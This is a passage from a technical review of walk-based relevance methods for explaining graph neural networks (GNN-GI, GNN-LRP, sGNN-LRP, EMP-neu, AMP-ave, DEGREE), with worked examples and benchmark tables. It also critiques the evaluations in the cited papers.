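Separating the layers also makes the scores easier to compute, because a chain of first derivatives replaces the derivative of order T. Schnake and colleagues call this version GNN-GI, for gradient times input. It starts at the output and works back through the layers.

In the original example, where the output is the 5 at node 2, GNN-GI first differentiates the output with respect to the weight of each final step and multiplies by that weight. This assigns 2 to the step 1→2, 3 to 2→2 and 0 to 3→2. Each of these numbers depends on weights in the first layer, so GNN-GI repeats the procedure on each number using those weights. The 2 splits into 4 from node 1 and −2 from node 2. The 3 splits into 4 from node 1, −2 from node 2 and 1 from node 3.

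| Walk, from input to output | Term of the polynomial | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1→2 | 4as₁ | 4 |
| 2→1→2 | −2a² | −2 |
| 1→2→2 | 4as₂ | 4 |
| 2→2→2 | −2s₂² | −2 |
| 3→2→2 | bs₂ | 1 |
| Total | f | 5 |

The walks 2→3→2 and 3→3→2 score 0 because node 3's first-layer ReLU is closed.

DIG, a software library for deep learning on graphs, implements GNN-GI as a short recursive function. The function differentiates a running score with respect to one layer's edge weights, multiplies each derivative by its weight, and calls itself on the result for the layer below. He, Mishne and colleagues give an equivalent formula for a neuron-level walk, which multiplies the input feature by the derivatives along each step. In the example, every step through an open ReLU has a derivative of 1, so the score of each open walk equals the value of the feature where it starts.

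GNN-GI has the same problems with biases and gradient shattering as gradient times input, so Schnake and colleagues use it mainly as a baseline for GNN-LRP.

### The GNN-LRP rule

GNN-LRP keeps the same nested procedure but replaces each gradient step with an LRP step. Consider a walk that passes from node J to node K and then on through L to the output. For a GCN, the relevance that reaches feature j of node J along this walk is

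R(J,j; K, L, …) = Σ over k in K of [ Λ(K,J) · H(J,j) · W↑(j,k) / z↑(K,k) ] · R(K,k; L, …)

The parts of the rule are:

- R(K,k; L, …) is the relevance that feature k of node K has already received along the rest of the walk.
- Λ(K,J) · H(J,j) · W↑(j,k) is the contribution of feature j of node J to that neuron. W↑(j,k) is the weight W(j,k) + γ · max(0, W(j,k)) from the gamma rule.
- z↑(K,k) is the sum of such contributions from all features of all nodes connected to K. It includes nodes that are not on the walk.

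GNN-LRP uses the same fraction as ordinary LRP, but it adds up only the relevance that feature j receives from the neurons of the node the walk visits, while ordinary LRP adds up the relevance from every node K. When the walk reaches the input, GNN-LRP adds up the relevances of the first node's features to get the walk's score. Without biases, the fractions for each neuron add up to 1, so the scores of all the walks add up to the output. Xiong and colleagues write the rule as a chain of matrix products, one matrix for each step of the walk.

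A node's relevance must stay a list, with one number per neuron, until the end of the calculation. Suppose node K has two neurons with relevances of 3 and −1, and feature j supplies half of the first neuron's sum and all of the second's. Feature j's share is then 0.5 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5. If we had already added the two relevances to get 2, we could not apply the two fractions separately.

Schnake and colleagues justify the rule by applying deep Taylor decomposition to the connections that lead into each neuron. They can repeat the argument in the layer below only if relevance there is again an activation times a roughly constant number. They also consider a simpler rule that treats the whole connection between two nodes as one input, instead of splitting it into connections between neurons. Relevance under this rule does not have the required form, so they can apply the argument to only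 one layer.

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues praise the theory behind GNN-LRP but warn that its approximations may be inaccurate. With γ = 0 and no biases, GNN-LRP gives the same scores as GNN-GI, and these are exact terms of the Taylor expansion for the networks that Proposition 1 covers. With γ above 0, the scores still add up to the output, but they generally aren't the coefficients of the network's own polynomial. The warning therefore applies to this more robust version, which Schnake and colleagues prefer. In the three-node example, γ makes no difference.

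### Getting a walk's score from automatic differentiation

Programs for training neural networks can differentiate an output with respect to any earlier quantity automatically. Schnake and colleagues use this facility to compute walk scores by rewriting each layer's forward calculation. Its output stays the same, but its derivatives follow the LRP rule. For a GCN layer with aggregated features Z, the three lines are

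P = ZW↑

Q = P × [ReLU(ZW) / P]

H = Q × M + [Q] × (1 − M)

All multiplications and divisions after the first line apply entry by entry. Square brackets mark quantities that the program treats as constants when it differentiates. The mask M is 1 for the neurons of the node that the walk visits in this layer and 0 for all others.

Q has the same value as the ordinary activation, because the two Ps cancel. When the program differentiates Q, however, it multiplies the derivative of P by the constant ratio of the activation to P, which gives the factor the gamma rule needs. The third line also leaves the values unchanged, but makes every node except the chosen one behave like a constant.

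After the rewritten forward pass, the program differentiates the output with respect to the features of the walk's first node. It then multiplies each derivative by its feature and adds up the products to get the relevance of the walk.

Setting the first-layer mask to node 2 gives the score of the walk 1→2→2 in the example. The output is still 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, but the 2 and the 0 are now constants and only the 3 depends on the input. Its derivative with respect to node 1's feature is 1, so the walk's score is 1 × 4 = 4. Without the mask, the derivative is 2 and the result is 8, the combined score of both walks from node 1. In general, removing the mask from a layer adds up the walks through all the nodes in that layer.

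A complete explanation takes one forward and one backward pass for each walk. The number of walks grows exponentially with depth, so deeper networks require a lot of computation. DIG loops over all walks, with γ = 2 in the first layer and γ = 1 in later ones. Its documentation warns that the method is "very model dependent" and that users must know how to modify it for other networks.

DIG's code departs from the gamma rule for graph isomorphism networks (GINs), a type of GNN with a small neural network inside each layer. It multiplies all the weights of that inner network by 1 + γ, instead of only the positive ones. Without biases, the extra factor cancels, and the code's version of the rule becomes LRP-0 in those layers.

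### Pooling walks into simpler scores

A user who finds walks too detailed can add up their scores. Summing by first node gives 4 + 4 = 8 for node 1, −2 − 2 = −4 for node 2 and 1 for node 3, which are the node scores of ordinary LRP. Summing by middle node gives 2, 3 and 0, the relevances of the first-layer copies. The individual walks also show that half of node 1's score of 8 went through its own first-layer copy and half through node 2's, which neither set of sums shows.

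Scoring edges also requires deciding whether to treat the same edge in different layers separately. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) does, and gives each edge in each layer the total score of the walks that use it there. In the example, the first-layer scores are 4 for 1→1, −2 for 2→1, 4 for 1→2, −2 for 2→2 and 1 for 3→2. The second-layer scores are 2 for 1→2, 3 for 2→2 and 0 for 3→2. The scores in each layer add up to 5.

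Combining the layers causes double counting again. Edge 1–2 gets −2 + 4 + 2 = 4, the same score as from gradient times input, and all the edges together get 10. Dividing each walk's score equally between its two steps corrects the total. Edge 1–2 then gets 2, edge 2–3 gets 0.5, and the self-connections of nodes 1 and 2 get 2 and 0.5.

Pooling walk scores into edge scores can lose the information that walks provide. Gui and colleagues give the example of a congested crossroads where cars arrive on two roads and leave on two others. A planner who wants to build an overpass needs to know which road the cars from each arriving road leave by, but scores for the four roads may show only that all four matter.

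Walks also give a score to any set of nodes. The relevance of a subgraph is the sum of the relevances of all walks that stay inside it, so nodes 1 and 2 together score 4 − 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. This number serves as an estimate of what the network would output for that part of the graph alone. One can check the estimate in the example by deleting the other nodes and running the network again:

| Nodes kept | Sum of node scores | Subgraph relevance | Actual output |
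|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The walk scores give closer estimates than the node scores because they leave out messages that would have to pass through a missing node. They are still wrong when node 1 is missing, because node 2's first-layer sum then becomes negative and its ReLU outputs zero, while the walk scores are calculated as if the ReLU stayed active.

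### Comparing the explanations on a synthetic task

Schnake and colleagues first compared the methods by eye on their two kinds of randomly grown graph, each with 20 nodes. In one kind, each new node is more likely to attach to a node that has many connections. In the other, it is more likely to attach to a node with few connections, and every fifth node makes two connections instead of one.

For a graph of the first kind, GNN-LRP assigned most of the evidence to walks that pass through or stay at the node with the most connections. Walks among poorly connected nodes had little relevance or counted slightly against the prediction. This fits how the graphs were made. GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, gave broadly similar results to GNN-LRP, but they were sparser and less detailed. GNN-GI was as detailed as GNN-LRP, but gave some regions too much positive or negative relevance.

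### Node flipping

To compare the methods numerically, Schnake and colleagues adapted pixel flipping, a test for image explanations that changes pixels in order of relevance and records the effect on the output. Their version, node flipping, adds or removes nodes. It has two tasks:

- In the activation task, the graph starts empty. At each step, the test adds the node that gives the resulting subgraph the highest estimated contribution. A good explanation should make the output rise quickly.
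- In the pruning task, the graph starts complete. At each step, the test removes the node whose loss should change the estimated contribution least. A good explanation should keep the output close to its original value for as long as possible.

The estimate for a subgraph is a sum of scores: over its nodes for node explanations, over the edges inside it for edge explanations, and over the bags whose edges all lie inside it for GNN-GI and GNN-LRP. The explanation determines the order of the nodes, and the curve then uses the outputs of the actual network.

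The final score is the mean height of that curve, averaged over many graphs. In the activation task the curve shows the output, so higher is better. In the pruning task it shows the absolute change from the original output, so lower is better.

Choosing one node at a time can miss a group of nodes that matter only together, which would put the walk-based methods at a disadvantage. Schnake and colleagues suggest sometimes choosing a node by its individual score instead, to reach new parts of the graph.

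They tested seven models:

- On the synthetic graphs, they trained a GCN, a GIN and a spectral network, which uses several powers of the adjacency matrix. Each had two interaction layers, and they forced all the biases to be zero or negative.
- For sentiment analysis, they trained a GCN on the grammatical structure of sentences. Its accuracy was about 77%.
- For chemistry, they trained two versions of SchNet, a GNN for molecules, on 110,000 molecules. One predicted energy and the other predicted the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is distributed.
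- For images, they used VGG-16, an existing classifier, and treated part of it as a GNN on a 14 × 14 grid.

Two of the baselines score nodes, one with gradient times input and the other with LRP. Schnake and colleagues name both after Pope and colleagues, whose 2019 study also scored nodes, but neither baseline is class activation mapping or excitation backpropagation. The other baselines are GNNExplainer and a random order. The first table gives the activation results, where higher is better.

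| Model | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | GNN-GI | Node scores (LRP) | Node scores (gradient × input) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, GCN | **2.72** | 2.65 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, GIN | **3.92** | 3.81 | 3.23 | 3.60 | 2.96 | 1.39 |
| Synthetic, spectral | **2.29** | 1.30 | 0.87 | 1.39 | −0.87 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 20.05 | **20.23** | 19.95 | 19.58 | 19.34 | 15.27 |
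| SchNet, energy (rescaled) | **10.47** | 10.41 | **10.47** | 10.39 | 10.39 | 8.00 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | **1.09** | 1.01 | **1.09** | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | **14.04** | – | 12.03 | 13.18 | 9.46 | 7.90 |

The second table gives the results for pruning, where lower is better.

| Model | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | GNN-GI | Node scores (LRP) | Node scores (gradient × input) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
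| Synthetic, GCN | **1.93** | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 2.36 | 3.39 |
| Synthetic, GIN | **2.85** | 3.05 | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.96 | 4.89 |
| Synthetic, spectral | **2.22** | 2.61 | 2.58 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 3.77 |
| Sentiment, GCN | **20.12** | 20.37 | 20.72 | 21.16 | 21.43 | 22.89 |
| SchNet, energy (rescaled) | **5.39** | 5.43 | **5.39** | 5.44 | 5.44 | 7.97 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | **0.26** | 0.28 | **0.26** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
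| VGG-16 | **6.05** | – | 7.78 | 6.67 | 10.02 | 11.47 |

GNN-LRP is best or joint best in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception is the activation task for sentiment, where GNNExplainer scored 20.23 and GNN-LRP scored 20.05. Schnake and colleagues conclude that GNN-LRP is "systematically the best method in our benchmark", which slightly overstates the result.

Some winning margins are smaller than that 0.18, such as the lead of 0.07 over GNNExplainer in the activation task for the synthetic GCN. The tables include no measure of variation between graphs or training runs, so it is hard to know how much these small differences mean. GNNExplainer's good result for activation is not very surprising, since it searches for edges that maximise the model's output and the task rewards a high output.

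The tables help separate the benefit of walks from the benefit of the gamma rule. Pooling GNN-LRP's walks by their first node gives the LRP node scores, so the difference between GNN-LRP and LRP measures the benefit of keeping the walks. It is positive in every row. The difference between GNN-GI and GNN-LRP measures the benefit of the gamma rule. For the synthetic GCN's activation task, this difference is 0.86, compared with 0.43 for keeping the walks. LRP node scores score higher than GNN-GI's walks in the activation task for all three synthetic models and for VGG-16. GNN-GI and GNN-LRP do not differ on SchNet because its structure allows only LRP-0.

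Later work suggests that GNNExplainer is a weaker baseline than it appeared. He, Mishne and colleagues found that its masks depend mostly on the sign of the edge gradients and little on their size. In a four-layer network that predicted a node's distance from an infected node, GNNExplainer's mask had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with a mask that selected every edge with a positive gradient. A method that ignores the size of an effect has less information for deciding which node to add or remove next.

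In 2022, Xiong and colleagues repeated the activation and pruning tasks on a dataset of molecules and one of sentences, with separate results for positive and negative examples. Walk-based scores beat GNNExplainer, a gradient method and Grad-CAM in six of the eight cases. That count uses each method's best setting of an extra parameter, which gives partial credit to walks that leave the subgraph. The original definition, which gives such walks no credit, was not always the best setting.

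Gui and colleagues compared GNN-LRP and GNN-GI with their own method, FlowX, which estimates the importance of walks by removing edges from individual layers. Variants of FlowX that they trained for each purpose did better on most of the nine datasets. But they converted all explanations into edge scores, so the comparison did not directly test how well the methods rank walks. The unusual weights in DIG's code may also have affected the results for GNN-LRP, because the baselines came from DIG and the reported comparisons used GINs.

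They also argue that GNN-LRP may be insensitive to a model's parameters, because gradient times input failed a test of this sensitivity on image classifiers. This evidence is indirect, since they do not report running the test on GNN-LRP. Checking a walk's score directly is difficult because, as Gui and colleagues point out, one cannot remove a walk by itself. Removing an edge from one layer removes every walk that uses the edge in that layer.

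## How are the important paths and subgraphs found among so many?

Every extra layer multiplies the number of walks. In the three-node example, seven walks reach node 2 through two layers, 41 through four layers and 8,119 through ten. In a graph where each node has four neighbours and a self-connection, each layer multiplies the number by five. GNN-LRP scores walks one at a time, so a complete explanation soon takes too long as the network gets deeper.

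Schnake and colleagues suggested two shortcuts. One groups nodes into "super-nodes", scores the walks between the groups, and expands only the most relevant into walks between single nodes. The other works back from the output and drops a walk once its relevance falls below a threshold. Both can miss important walks because positive and negative scores cancel. A group of walks that totals 1 may contain scores of 30 and −29, and a small relevance can split into similarly large positive and negative shares one layer further down.

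Two later papers by Xiong and colleagues avoid listing the walks. The first (ICML 2022) shows how to add up the scores of all the walks inside a subgraph, and the second (ICML 2023) shows how to search for the highest-scoring walks.

### A walk's score as a product

The score of a neuron-level walk is a product. It starts with the relevance r of the walk's last neuron, and each step back towards the input multiplies it by the fraction T that the LRP rule passes down:

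R(walk) = r × T₁ × T₂ × … × T_L

In the three-node example, the output neuron has a relevance of 5. It passes 2/5 of this to the first-layer copy of node 1 and 3/5 to that of node 2. Those copies pass on the following fractions of what they receive:

| First-layer copy | Fraction to node 1 | Fraction to node 2 | Fraction to node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 2 | −1 | none |
| Node 2 | 4/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

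The walk 1→2→2 therefore scores 5 × 3/5 × 4/3 = 4, the same as before.

Xiong and colleagues noticed that the probability of a path through a Markov chain has the same form. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position, so the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Here, the process can be pictured as a particle that starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time, landing on one neuron in each layer. Adding up paths through a Markov chain efficiently requires only the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), which holds for any numbers. The same method therefore works for the LRP fractions, even though they are not probabilities, since some are negative and some exceed 1.

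The relevance of a subgraph corresponds to the probability that the particle never leaves it. For nodes 1 and 2, the sum over four walks factorises into

5 × [2/5 × (2 − 1) + 3/5 × (4/3 − 2/3)] = 4

The sum in each inner bracket needs to be worked out only once, however many walks share it. Xiong and colleagues turn this into a propagation rule called subgraph GNN-LRP, or sGNN-LRP:

r(J) = Σ over K in S of T(J,K) · r(K)

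Here S is the subgraph, r(K) is the list of relevances of node K's neurons, and T(J,K) is the matrix of fractions that those neurons pass to the neurons of node J in the layer below. Ordinary LRP instead sums over every node K, and GNN-LRP uses only one. After the last step, the subgraph's score is the sum of the relevances of the input features in S.

To score the subgraph of nodes 2 and 3, the rule discards the relevance at the first-layer copy of node 1, which is 2. The copy of node 2 has a relevance of 3, which splits into 4 for node 1, −2 for node 2 and 1 for node 3. The rule also discards node 1's share, so the subgraph scores −2 + 1 = −1.

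In code, sGNN-LRP differs from GNN-LRP's masked calculation for a single walk only in that the mask is 1 for all the subgraph's nodes in every layer, instead of for one node per layer. Schnake and colleagues had already proposed such masks for their super-nodes. The forward pass still runs on the whole graph, so the fractions depend on activations that nodes outside the subgraph helped to produce. The score can therefore differ from the network's output on the subgraph alone.

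### How much time this saves

For a subgraph of |S| nodes and a network of L layers, the running time of sGNN-LRP grows as L|S|², while that of scoring the walks separately grows as |S|^L. Xiong and colleagues timed both on subgraphs of five nodes. Their main synthetic dataset, BA-2motif, consists of 25-node random graphs that each contain one of two five-node patterns, a house or a ring, and the network has to identify which one is present. The number after each model's name is its number of layers.

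| Dataset and model | Walk by walk (ms) | sGNN-LRP (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif, GIN-3 | 224 | 4.22 |
| BA-2motif, GIN-5 | 6,070 | 6.44 |
| BA-2motif, GIN-7 | 142,000 | 9.81 |
| MUTAG (molecules), GIN-3 | 4,230 | 28.90 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules), GIN-3 | 4,280 | 26.68 |
| REDDIT-BINARY (online discussions), GIN-5 | failed | 195.43 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences), GCN-3 | 316,000 | 29.94 |

"Failed" means that the calculation ran out of memory or took more than 360 seconds. On the seven-layer network, sGNN-LRP was about 14,000 times faster. It was also faster than GNNExplainer and took about as long as a simple gradient method.

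The baseline was probably slower than necessary. Its time on BA-2motif grows by a factor of 23 to 27 for every two extra layers. This is close to 5² = 25, the growth expected if it tried every sequence that can be formed from five nodes, including those that jump between unconnected nodes. These graphs have only about as many edges as nodes, so most such sequences are impossible. A version that followed only real edges would take less time, though the time would still grow exponentially with depth.

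Fast subgraph scores also make it practical to measure interactions. The interaction between two nodes is their joint score minus their separate scores. In the example, nodes 1 and 2 score 4 together, while node 1 scores 0 alone and node 2 scores −2. Their interaction is 4 − 0 − (−2) = 6, which is the total score of the walks that visit both nodes. Xiong and colleagues use the three-way version of this formula to score combinations of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms in a molecule.

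### Partial credit for walks that leave

Node 1 alone scores 0 because every walk in the example must end at node 2, yet the output depends heavily on node 1. Xiong and colleagues argue that a subgraph should count as important only if the model makes almost the same prediction from the subgraph alone and a drastically different one without it. The original score addresses only the first condition.

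Their generalised score includes every walk that visits the subgraph at least once, and multiplies the walk's relevance by a discount α, between 0 and 1, once for each layer in which the walk is outside the subgraph. Setting α = 0 gives the original score. With α = 0.5, the subgraph of nodes 1 and 2 scores 4.5 instead of 4, because the walk 3→2→2, which has a relevance of 1 and is outside the subgraph once, adds 0.5. With α = 1, the score equals the output minus the original score of all the other nodes, which estimates how much the output would fall if the subgraph were missing.

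The calculation needs two backward passes. The first uses a mask that is 1 inside the subgraph and α outside, so it also includes walks that never visit the subgraph. The second adds up the contributions of those walks so they can be subtracted.

A graph with M nodes has 2^M possible sets of nodes, so a quick way of scoring subgraphs is not enough to find the best one. Xiong and colleagues use the greedy search from the activation task, which adds one node at a time. Discounting can help this search start well. In the example, nodes 1 and 3 tie for first place with α = 0, since both score 0 alone. With α = 0.5, nodes 1, 2 and 3 score 2.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so the search begins with node 1.

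The effect of discounting in the experiments depended on the dataset. On BA-2motif, where one can check whether the first five nodes chosen are the pattern, values of α near 0 worked best, which makes sense because the rest of each graph is random. On MUTAG and Graph-SST2, a positive α sometimes gave better results, both when adding nodes and when removing them. Xiong and colleagues leave choosing α in advance to future work.

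### Searching for the highest-scoring walks

Subgraph scores are useful to someone who already has a set of nodes in mind. To find individual walks, Xiong and colleagues replace the sums in the calculation with maximums. The result is the max-product algorithm, also known as the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path through a Markov chain.

The algorithm works back from the output. For each neuron in a layer, it records only the best route from that neuron to the output. When it reaches the input, it picks the neuron with the highest score and follows the recorded steps. Keeping only the best route is safe as long as no fraction is negative, because multiplying two routes' scores by the same positive fraction does not change which is higher, while a negative fraction reverses their order.

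Xiong and colleagues therefore rank neuron-level walks by the absolute value of their scores. Some high-ranking walks can have negative scores, so the search continues down the ranking until it has found K positive ones. In the three-node example, the ranked scores are 4, 4, −2, −2 and 1, so finding the top three positive walks requires going through all five.

To find the next walk, the algorithm groups the remaining walks by the first layer in which they differ from the walk just found. Suppose it finds 1→1→2 first. The remaining walks either start at a different node, or start at node 1 but continue to a different node. The best walk in the first group has an absolute score of 2. The best in the second group, 1→2→2, has a score of 4, so it comes second overall. The algorithm can then divide the second group in the same way. It has already computed most of the routes it needs, so finding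 each additional walk takes little extra computation.

This algorithm is called EMP-neu (exact max-product search for neuron-level walks). Xiong and colleagues prove that it is exact. Finding the top walk takes time proportional to LM²N², where M is the number of nodes and N is the largest number of neurons per node. On two BA-2motif graphs, its top 100 walks matched those from an exhaustive search, and it took 3.4 seconds instead of over three hours.

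The number of walks the search must check to find K positive ones varies a lot. On ten MUTAG graphs, more than half of the top walks were positive when γ was at least 0.2, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the search typically checks fewer than 2K. But in one of the two BA-2motif graphs, the 64 largest walks were all negative. In the other, all of the top 100 passed through the same two neuron positions in the middle layers, and the first 54 had almost identical scores, so a list of neuron-level walks can be quite repetitive.

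### Why searching by node is harder

Users usually want to know which nodes a walk visits, not which neurons. The score of a node-level walk is the sum of the scores of all the neuron-level walks inside it, so many small contributions can outweigh a single large one. The highest-scoring neuron-level walk may therefore follow different nodes from the highest-scoring node-level walk.

The search also loses the property that made it safe to forget routes. Suppose that a carbon atom has two neurons and is bonded to another carbon and a nitrogen. Its first neuron responds equally to all three atoms, itself included, and its second responds only to nitrogen. From this atom, a walk can continue towards the output through atom P or atom Q:

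| Continuation | Relevance of first neuron | Relevance of second neuron | Total | Largest share for one input atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through P | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Through Q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The route through P has the higher total, but only 1 of it goes to each of the three atoms. The route through Q has its entire total of 2 going to the nitrogen. The best complete walk therefore takes the route through Q despite its lower total, and the best route depends on where the walk started.

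Xiong and colleagues' approximate algorithm, AMP-ave (approximate max-product search by averaging), still chooses by the total. It would keep P here and score the best walk at 1 instead of 2. The method assumes that all the neurons of a node divide their relevance in the same way, so that each neuron's fractions can be replaced with their average. If this is true, the method is exact, apart from problems with negative numbers. AMP-ave uses the averages only to choose the next node and keeps the separate neuron relevances in its calculations, so the error does not build up as long as the choices are right. Searching for several walks can also correct a wrong choice, because dividing the remaining walks makes the algorithm try other continuations.

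The same difficulty occurs in hidden Markov models, in which unseen states produce visible symbols. Finding the most likely string of symbols means maximising over the symbols while summing over the states, just as a node-level search maximises over nodes while summing over neurons. *Parsing Inside-Out* proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast exact algorithm works for all cases unless P = NP. *The posterior-Viterbi*, which concerns the related problem of finding the most probable labelling, also uses an approximate method. The string problem is a special case of a node-level search with arbitrary nonnegative fractions. The fractions in a GNN are constrained because all the nodes share the same weights, so the search might be easier there.

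### How accurate AMP-ave is

Xiong and colleagues compared AMP-ave with an exhaustive search on ten graphs from each of four datasets. AMP-ave found most of the true top walks when γ was at least 0.2. Its accuracy was low under LRP-0, but they consider this a minor problem because LRP-0 explains GNNs poorly. For their other experiments, they lowered γ steadily from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last.

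They also tested the averaging assumption by measuring the cosine similarity between each neuron's fractions and the average. The mean similarity was above 0.8 on all four datasets. But cosine similarity compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, not their size. In the molecular datasets, each atom starts with a single nonzero feature, which marks its element. So in the first layer, the nonzero lists for a pair of atoms all lie along the same line, even when one neuron passes down a third of its relevance and another all of it. The carbon example would get a perfect similarity of 1 in that layer, although AMP-ave makes the wrong choice. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy and do not fully understand how accuracy relates to this similarity.

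Negative totals are another possible source of error. AMP-ave does not use absolute values, because the sum of the absolute values can be very different from the absolute value of the sum. Totals were rarely negative on MUTAG and Graph-SST2, but on BA-2motif 2.7% were negative, 5.3% were positive and the rest were zero, so about a third of the nonzero totals were negative.

Xiong and colleagues suggest a possible improvement: grouping neurons that divide their relevance in similar ways and searching over the groups. The amount of computation would again grow exponentially with depth, however.

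AMP-ave also uses much less memory than EMP-neu, which stores a fraction for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. For one layer of a network with 1,000 nodes and 32 neurons per node, that is about a billion numbers. AMP-ave can work directly from the activations and weights, which total about a million numbers.

### Finding the route of an infection

To test AMP-ave on larger graphs, Xiong and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics, each among 1,000 people joined by random one-way connections. Two percent were infected at the start. In each of four time steps, every infected person infected each of their neighbours with a probability of 0.6. They trained a four-layer GCN to predict who would be infected at the end. Its accuracy was 82.51%, close to the 83.1% of an "oracle" given the simulation's rules and parameters.

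The simulation records who infected whom, so one can check whether an explanation recovers the chain of infection that led to a particular person. AMP-ave's top five walks included the true chain in 94.22% of cases, close to the oracle's result. Xiong and colleagues also built walks from the 25 edges that scored highest under integrated gradients, and these walks did clearly worse.

The task is easier than one would expect from the size of the graph. Each person has about four incoming connections, so roughly 340 chains of up to four steps lead to a typical person. Only about 2% of these, or seven, would start with someone who was initially infected. In the case Xiong and colleagues illustrate, there were just three possible chains, and AMP-ave ranked them as its top three. This is good evidence that AMP-ave can find chains that start with an infected person, but weaker evidence that it can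 pick the right one among them.

On BA-2motif, AMP-ave gave each edge the score of the best walk that used it, and found all the edges of the house or ring sooner than four edge-scoring methods, including GNNExplainer.

The following table shows how many seconds each method took on the two datasets.

| Method | BA-2motif | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 walks | 0.123 | 1.217 |
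| AMP-ave, top 1,000 walks | 2.574 | 86.006 |
| Integrated gradients (edges) | 0.124 | 0.514 |
| GNNExplainer (edges) | 0.371 | 60.621 |
| GNN-LRP, all walks | 15.879 | more than 10¹¹ |

The last figure, more than 3,000 years, is misleading. Each person has about four incoming connections and a self-connection, so only about 5⁴ = 625 walks along real edges lead to a typical person. To reach 10¹¹ seconds, the estimate must include an enormous number of sequences that jump between unconnected people. An exhaustive search that skipped these sequences should be feasible on this graph, but not on much denser graphs or with many more layers.

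### Is there an exact algorithm for nodes?

He, Mishne and colleagues (KDD 2025) state a theorem that one can find the top node-level walk exactly in about the time AMP-ave takes. They first observe that AMP-ave is the standard longest-path algorithm for directed graphs without cycles, applied to the unfolded diagram of the network. This observation already makes AMP-ave faster, because the algorithm needs to check only real edges. On the infection graphs, that reduces the number of pairs to check in each layer from a million to about 5,000.

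He, Mishne and colleagues' own algorithm also works back from the output. For each copy of a node, it stores one continuation and the product of the derivatives along it. To score a step to an earlier node, it multiplies this product by the derivative for the step and by the earlier node's features. They argue that the algorithm avoids AMP-ave's approximation because it adds up the neurons only at the end.

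They tested it on a similar infection task, where a four-layer network predicts a person's distance from the nearest infected person. The network was perfectly accurate, and they explained only predictions with a single shortest path. Their algorithm recovered 99.07% of these paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave, and both took about eight seconds. But the comparison used LRP-0, the setting where AMP-ave is known to be inaccurate, so it doesn't show how the two compare under the gamma rule.

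The proof of the theorem also has a gap. It relies on the standard longest-path algorithm, which works only if the best continuation from a node is the same wherever the walk started. The carbon example breaks this condition when nodes have several neurons. Negative weights can break it even with one neuron per node. The algorithm of He, Mishne and colleagues stores a single continuation for each node, as AMP-ave does, so it would also choose P in the carbon example.

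The two algorithms should make the same choices in a ReLU network without biases under LRP-0, because the features multiplied by the derivatives then equal the LRP relevances. The difference of eight percentage points must therefore have another cause, possibly the treatment of biases or the implementation of AMP-ave. He, Mishne and colleagues describe AMP-ave as averaging the columns of the LRP matrix, whereas Xiong and colleagues keep the original matrix when they pass relevance down.

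No later algorithm appears to have a proof that covers several neurons per node. Comparing the existing algorithms' top walks with the true highest-scoring walks would be a more direct test than comparing them with the path of the infection, which the network may not have used. Finding the true highest-scoring walks would again require scoring only about 625 walks for a typical prediction, because the infection graphs of He, Mishne and colleagues have about four incoming edges per node.

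## Do different decompositions of the same prediction agree?

In the example, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave nodes 1, 2 and 3 scores of 8, −4 and 1. GNN-LRP divided those scores among walks without changing any node's total, as expected, since both methods apply the same rule to each neuron. Two other decomposition methods, DEGREE and GOAt, work differently. DEGREE follows part of the input forward through the network, while GOAt writes the output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors.

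### DEGREE follows a group of nodes forward

*DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts contextual decomposition, a method for explaining networks that process text. The user picks a group of nodes as the target, and the rest form the background. DEGREE then splits every number in the network into a target portion and a background portion. Each node's input features belong entirely to one portion, and the target portion of the output is the group's score.

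Each operation in a graph convolutional network needs a rule for splitting its result:

- Convolution: DEGREE aggregates each portion separately and multiplies it by the layer's weights. Both steps are linear, so the two results add up to the layer's normal result.
- Bias: if the portions are now γ and β, the target receives |γ| / (|γ| + |β|) of the bias and the background receives the rest.
- ReLU: the new target portion is ReLU(γ). The background gets whatever remains of the neuron's actual output, which is ReLU(γ + β) − ReLU(γ).

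Suppose a neuron receives 4 from the target and −1 from the background, and has a bias of −0.5. DEGREE assigns −0.4 of the bias to the target and −0.1 to the background, so their contributions become 3.6 and −1.1, which add up to the neuron's output of 2.5. LRP-0 would instead assign part of the relevance to the bias itself and not propagate that part any further.

The three-node example has no biases. With node 1 as the target, the first-layer target portions are 4 at node 1, 4 at node 2 and 0 at node 3, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The second layer sums them at node 2, so node 1 scores 8. The background portion is −3, so the total is 5.

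With node 2 as the target, all three first-layer portions are −2. The ReLU turns them into 0, so node 2 scores 0. Node 3 scores 2, because it contributes 1 to the first-layer copy of node 2 and 1 to its own copy. In the actual network, node 3's own ReLU outputs 0, but DEGREE applies the ReLU to the 1 before adding the background's −2.

| Method | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
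| LRP-0 | 8 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| DEGREE, with each node alone as the target | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Drop in output when the node's feature becomes 0 | 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 |

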